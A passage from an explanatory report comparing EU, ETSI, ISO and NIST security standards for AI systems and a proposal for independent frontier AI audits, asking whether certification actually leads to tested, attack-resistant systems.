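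The Commission announced the first listed standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

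The cybersecurity standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, went out for comment in May, and the German comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft goes further than the Act, with clauses on poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, on what the attacker knows, and on the events that should trigger a test. Another clause, on acceptance criteria, could supply the missing pass mark. But the chapter on testing takes up about four pages, and the acceptance criteria less than one, which leaves little room for numerical thresholds for different kinds of system.

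The draft also lets a provider use another measure when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible because no single test suits both a credit model and a chatbot, but it means two compliant providers may have run quite different tests.

In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the standards bodies' work on EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

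### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, has already finished a security standard for AI. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering the AI life cycle from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. A system that meets the standard is not presumed to conform to the AI Act.

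Some of its requirements would have helped the insurer. Organisations "shall" keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. A careful inventory would show that the closed-claim summaries feed the retraining job, which is the route the garage owner used. They "shall" also repeat the evaluation of any released model they plan to use, so the insurer couldn't rely on the publisher's figures for its base model. Developers who offer customers an interface must limit attacks through it, for example by capping the query rate.

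In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers and operators shall test a system before release and deployment, and operators shall log what the system and its users do. Using independent testers and analysing the logs are only recommended. On a literal reading, the insurer could comply by running a short in-house test and keeping logs that nobody analyses.

ETSI does not name any attack that testers must try or any result that the system must reach. It requires in one provision that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but nobody can fully demonstrate that. In another provision, it accepts that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems after controls are in place. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking conformity.

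### The ISO certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews that an organisation uses to run part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the development and use of AI. Both require an organisation to define a scope, assess its risks, choose controls and record why it chose them, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify the management system.

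The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 reference controls, including physical protection of equipment and security testing of software, which would cover the insurer's tablets and servers. ISO/IEC 42001 adds controls for the quality of training data, the effects of an AI system on people, and the system's verification and validation. Under both standards, the organisation chooses the test methods, decides what result is good enough, and can leave out a reference control if it justifies the omission.

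BSI's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment*, which gives the scope of a European technical report, distinguishes between assessing a product, a process, a management system and an organisation. A customer who sees both ISO certificates on the insurer's website learns about its management systems, but can't tell from the certificates whether anyone has tested the assistant by sending it a hostile invoice.

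### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's work is the least advanced of these. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies and anyone else who wants to use it. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays will cover components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings.

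By late October 2026, NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models. In the outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking how technical and detailed the overlays should be. NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name that October, after an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term.

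The parent catalogue already has a control for penetration testing, so an overlay could be most useful if it specified what testers should attack in a model and how they should report the result. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* reports that NIST has separately asked the public how to measure the security of AI agents, so a numerical requirement for agents is probably some way off.

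| Requirement | Process | Document | Named test | Measured result | Layers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (applies from December 2027) | Measures against listed attacks | Instructions for use; technical file | None | Accuracy only | Mainly logical; the others through the general duty |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Identify threats, weaknesses and risks | Yes | Types of test, such as adversarial and red-team | Acceptance criteria, still in draft | Logical and application; leaves conventional infrastructure to other standards |
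| EN 18286 (listed) | Quality management | Yes | None for attacks | None for attacks | None directly |
| ETSI baseline (in force) | Yes | Inventory, audit trail, data sources | Testing required, method open | None | Logical and application; no provision on sensors or chips |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes | Yes | Method open | Organisation decides | Physical (equipment and premises) and application |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | Method open | Organisation decides | Logical and application |
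| NIST overlays (in development) | Controls from SP 800-53 | Yes | Penetration testing in the parent catalogue | None so far | Physical through the parent catalogue; logical and application through the overlays |

None of the seven documents names a specific attack and sets a limit on how often it may succeed. Assessors can also easily miss physical evasion, such as a patterned film on a car door, because the documents that cover equipment focus on protecting it from theft and damage.

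### How an outside audit proceeds

The AI Act doesn't always require an outsider to check the evidence. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, AI in regulated products counts as high-risk if the product needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to do this work. For most other high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider may do the assessment itself.

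*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The same steps would work for a smaller firm such as the insurer.

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, and to include systems the company uses only internally. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor who cleared the insurer's classifier without checking where its labels come from would make this error.

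Depending on the scope, the auditor may need access to the model's internals, records of training and computing use, governance documents and staff for interviews. A company can protect its secrets by letting only part of the audit team read certain files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers on controlled terms. They don't regard a penetration test as a substitute for an audit, because isolated evaluations of a model or system can't verify every claim a company makes.

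The auditor then gathers evidence. She should choose her own measures and criteria, since a company allowed to choose them could select a test it will pass. She should also be free to widen the scope if she finds something unexpected.

The assessment ends with an opinion, in a report that gives the scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. The company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board receives the full report, and outsiders may get a redacted one. The opinion should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stop being true.

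Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
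| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deepest verification | The same, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how far readers can trust the audit, not how secure the system is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company protects its weights badly. Even an AAL-4 audit, which rules out deception by the company, could miss a backdoor that a supplier planted without the company's knowledge.

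It also matters who pays the auditor, a point two interviewed practitioners made about certificates. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw their accreditation. They also call for research into other ways to pay for audits. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess, certify or insure AI, such as Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, and would probably gain from more demand for audits.

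### Do requirements lead to better security?

Supporters of mandatory requirements argue that they give security work a budget and an owner. For example, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would address the split responsibility that practitioners described, at least inside the largest developers. DG CNECT's report does not measure whether any provider has spent more or found more weaknesses because of the code.

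Informal evidence suggests that deadlines make companies act. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the European committee that drafts the AI standards describes reactions to the planned delay of the AI Act. Compliance teams were putting their plans away, developers were glad to avoid documentation, and people asked whether to cancel training on the high-risk rules. The writer, who advises companies on these rules, urges them to carry on. If the account is typical, the law had prompted work that stopped once a delay was planned, and some of that work may have been paperwork that companies saw no other reason to do.

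Supporters also expect comparable evidence, and cite connected household devices as a precedent. ETSI has a baseline security standard for these devices and a second document that describes how to test each requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal security office as saying that the test document makes results comparable. But the baseline mostly targets elementary weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, and two laboratories would agree far more easily on whether a device has a default password than on whether an AI assistant resists injected instructions.

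Critics reply that a provider can be certified for its procedures without anyone testing its model. The wording of the documents supports them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to showing compliance, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its model had failed every test. The order in which the EU's standards have appeared also fits the criticism, since providers can already claim conformity for quality management but not for resistance to attack.

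In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and Kuch argue that the Act's reliance on procedures from older product laws leads to a risk classification that doesn't adequately consider risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all. Because this is a legal analysis, they identify how an assessment could go wrong but don't show how often that happens.

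The other objection is that mandatory tests go out of date. For example, Article 15's list of attacks, published in 2024, does not name prompt injection, although the general duty to resist attackers could cover it. The draft standard of 2026 defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a section on generative models. If the Act had prescribed a fixed set of tests instead of a general duty, providers would not have had to test with a hostile document until a new law or standard required it.

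A certificate can also become outdated even if the rules don't change. The insurer retrains its classifier every quarter, so an annual test examines only one of the four models it uses that year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) attempts to solve this problem. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, the specification provides a framework for assessing conformity continuously, particularly for systems that change over time.

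A workable rule might therefore specify what evidence an assessment must provide without listing the attacks to test. It could require an independent team to run an adaptive test after every major change and report the attacker's assumed access, the number of attempts and the success rate. Buyers could compare such reports more easily than certificates, and the rule wouldn't need rewriting each time researchers found a new attack. The test would cost more than a checklist, and its quality would depend on the testers' skill.

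Neither side has a comparison of how certified and uncertified systems fare under attack. Researchers could run one by recruiting firms that had applied for the same certificate and comparing those that had just obtained it with those still waiting to start. Testers who didn't know which firms were certified would spend the same number of days attacking each system. If certification cut the share of systems they could penetrate from 60 to 40 per cent, a study with about 97 systems in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
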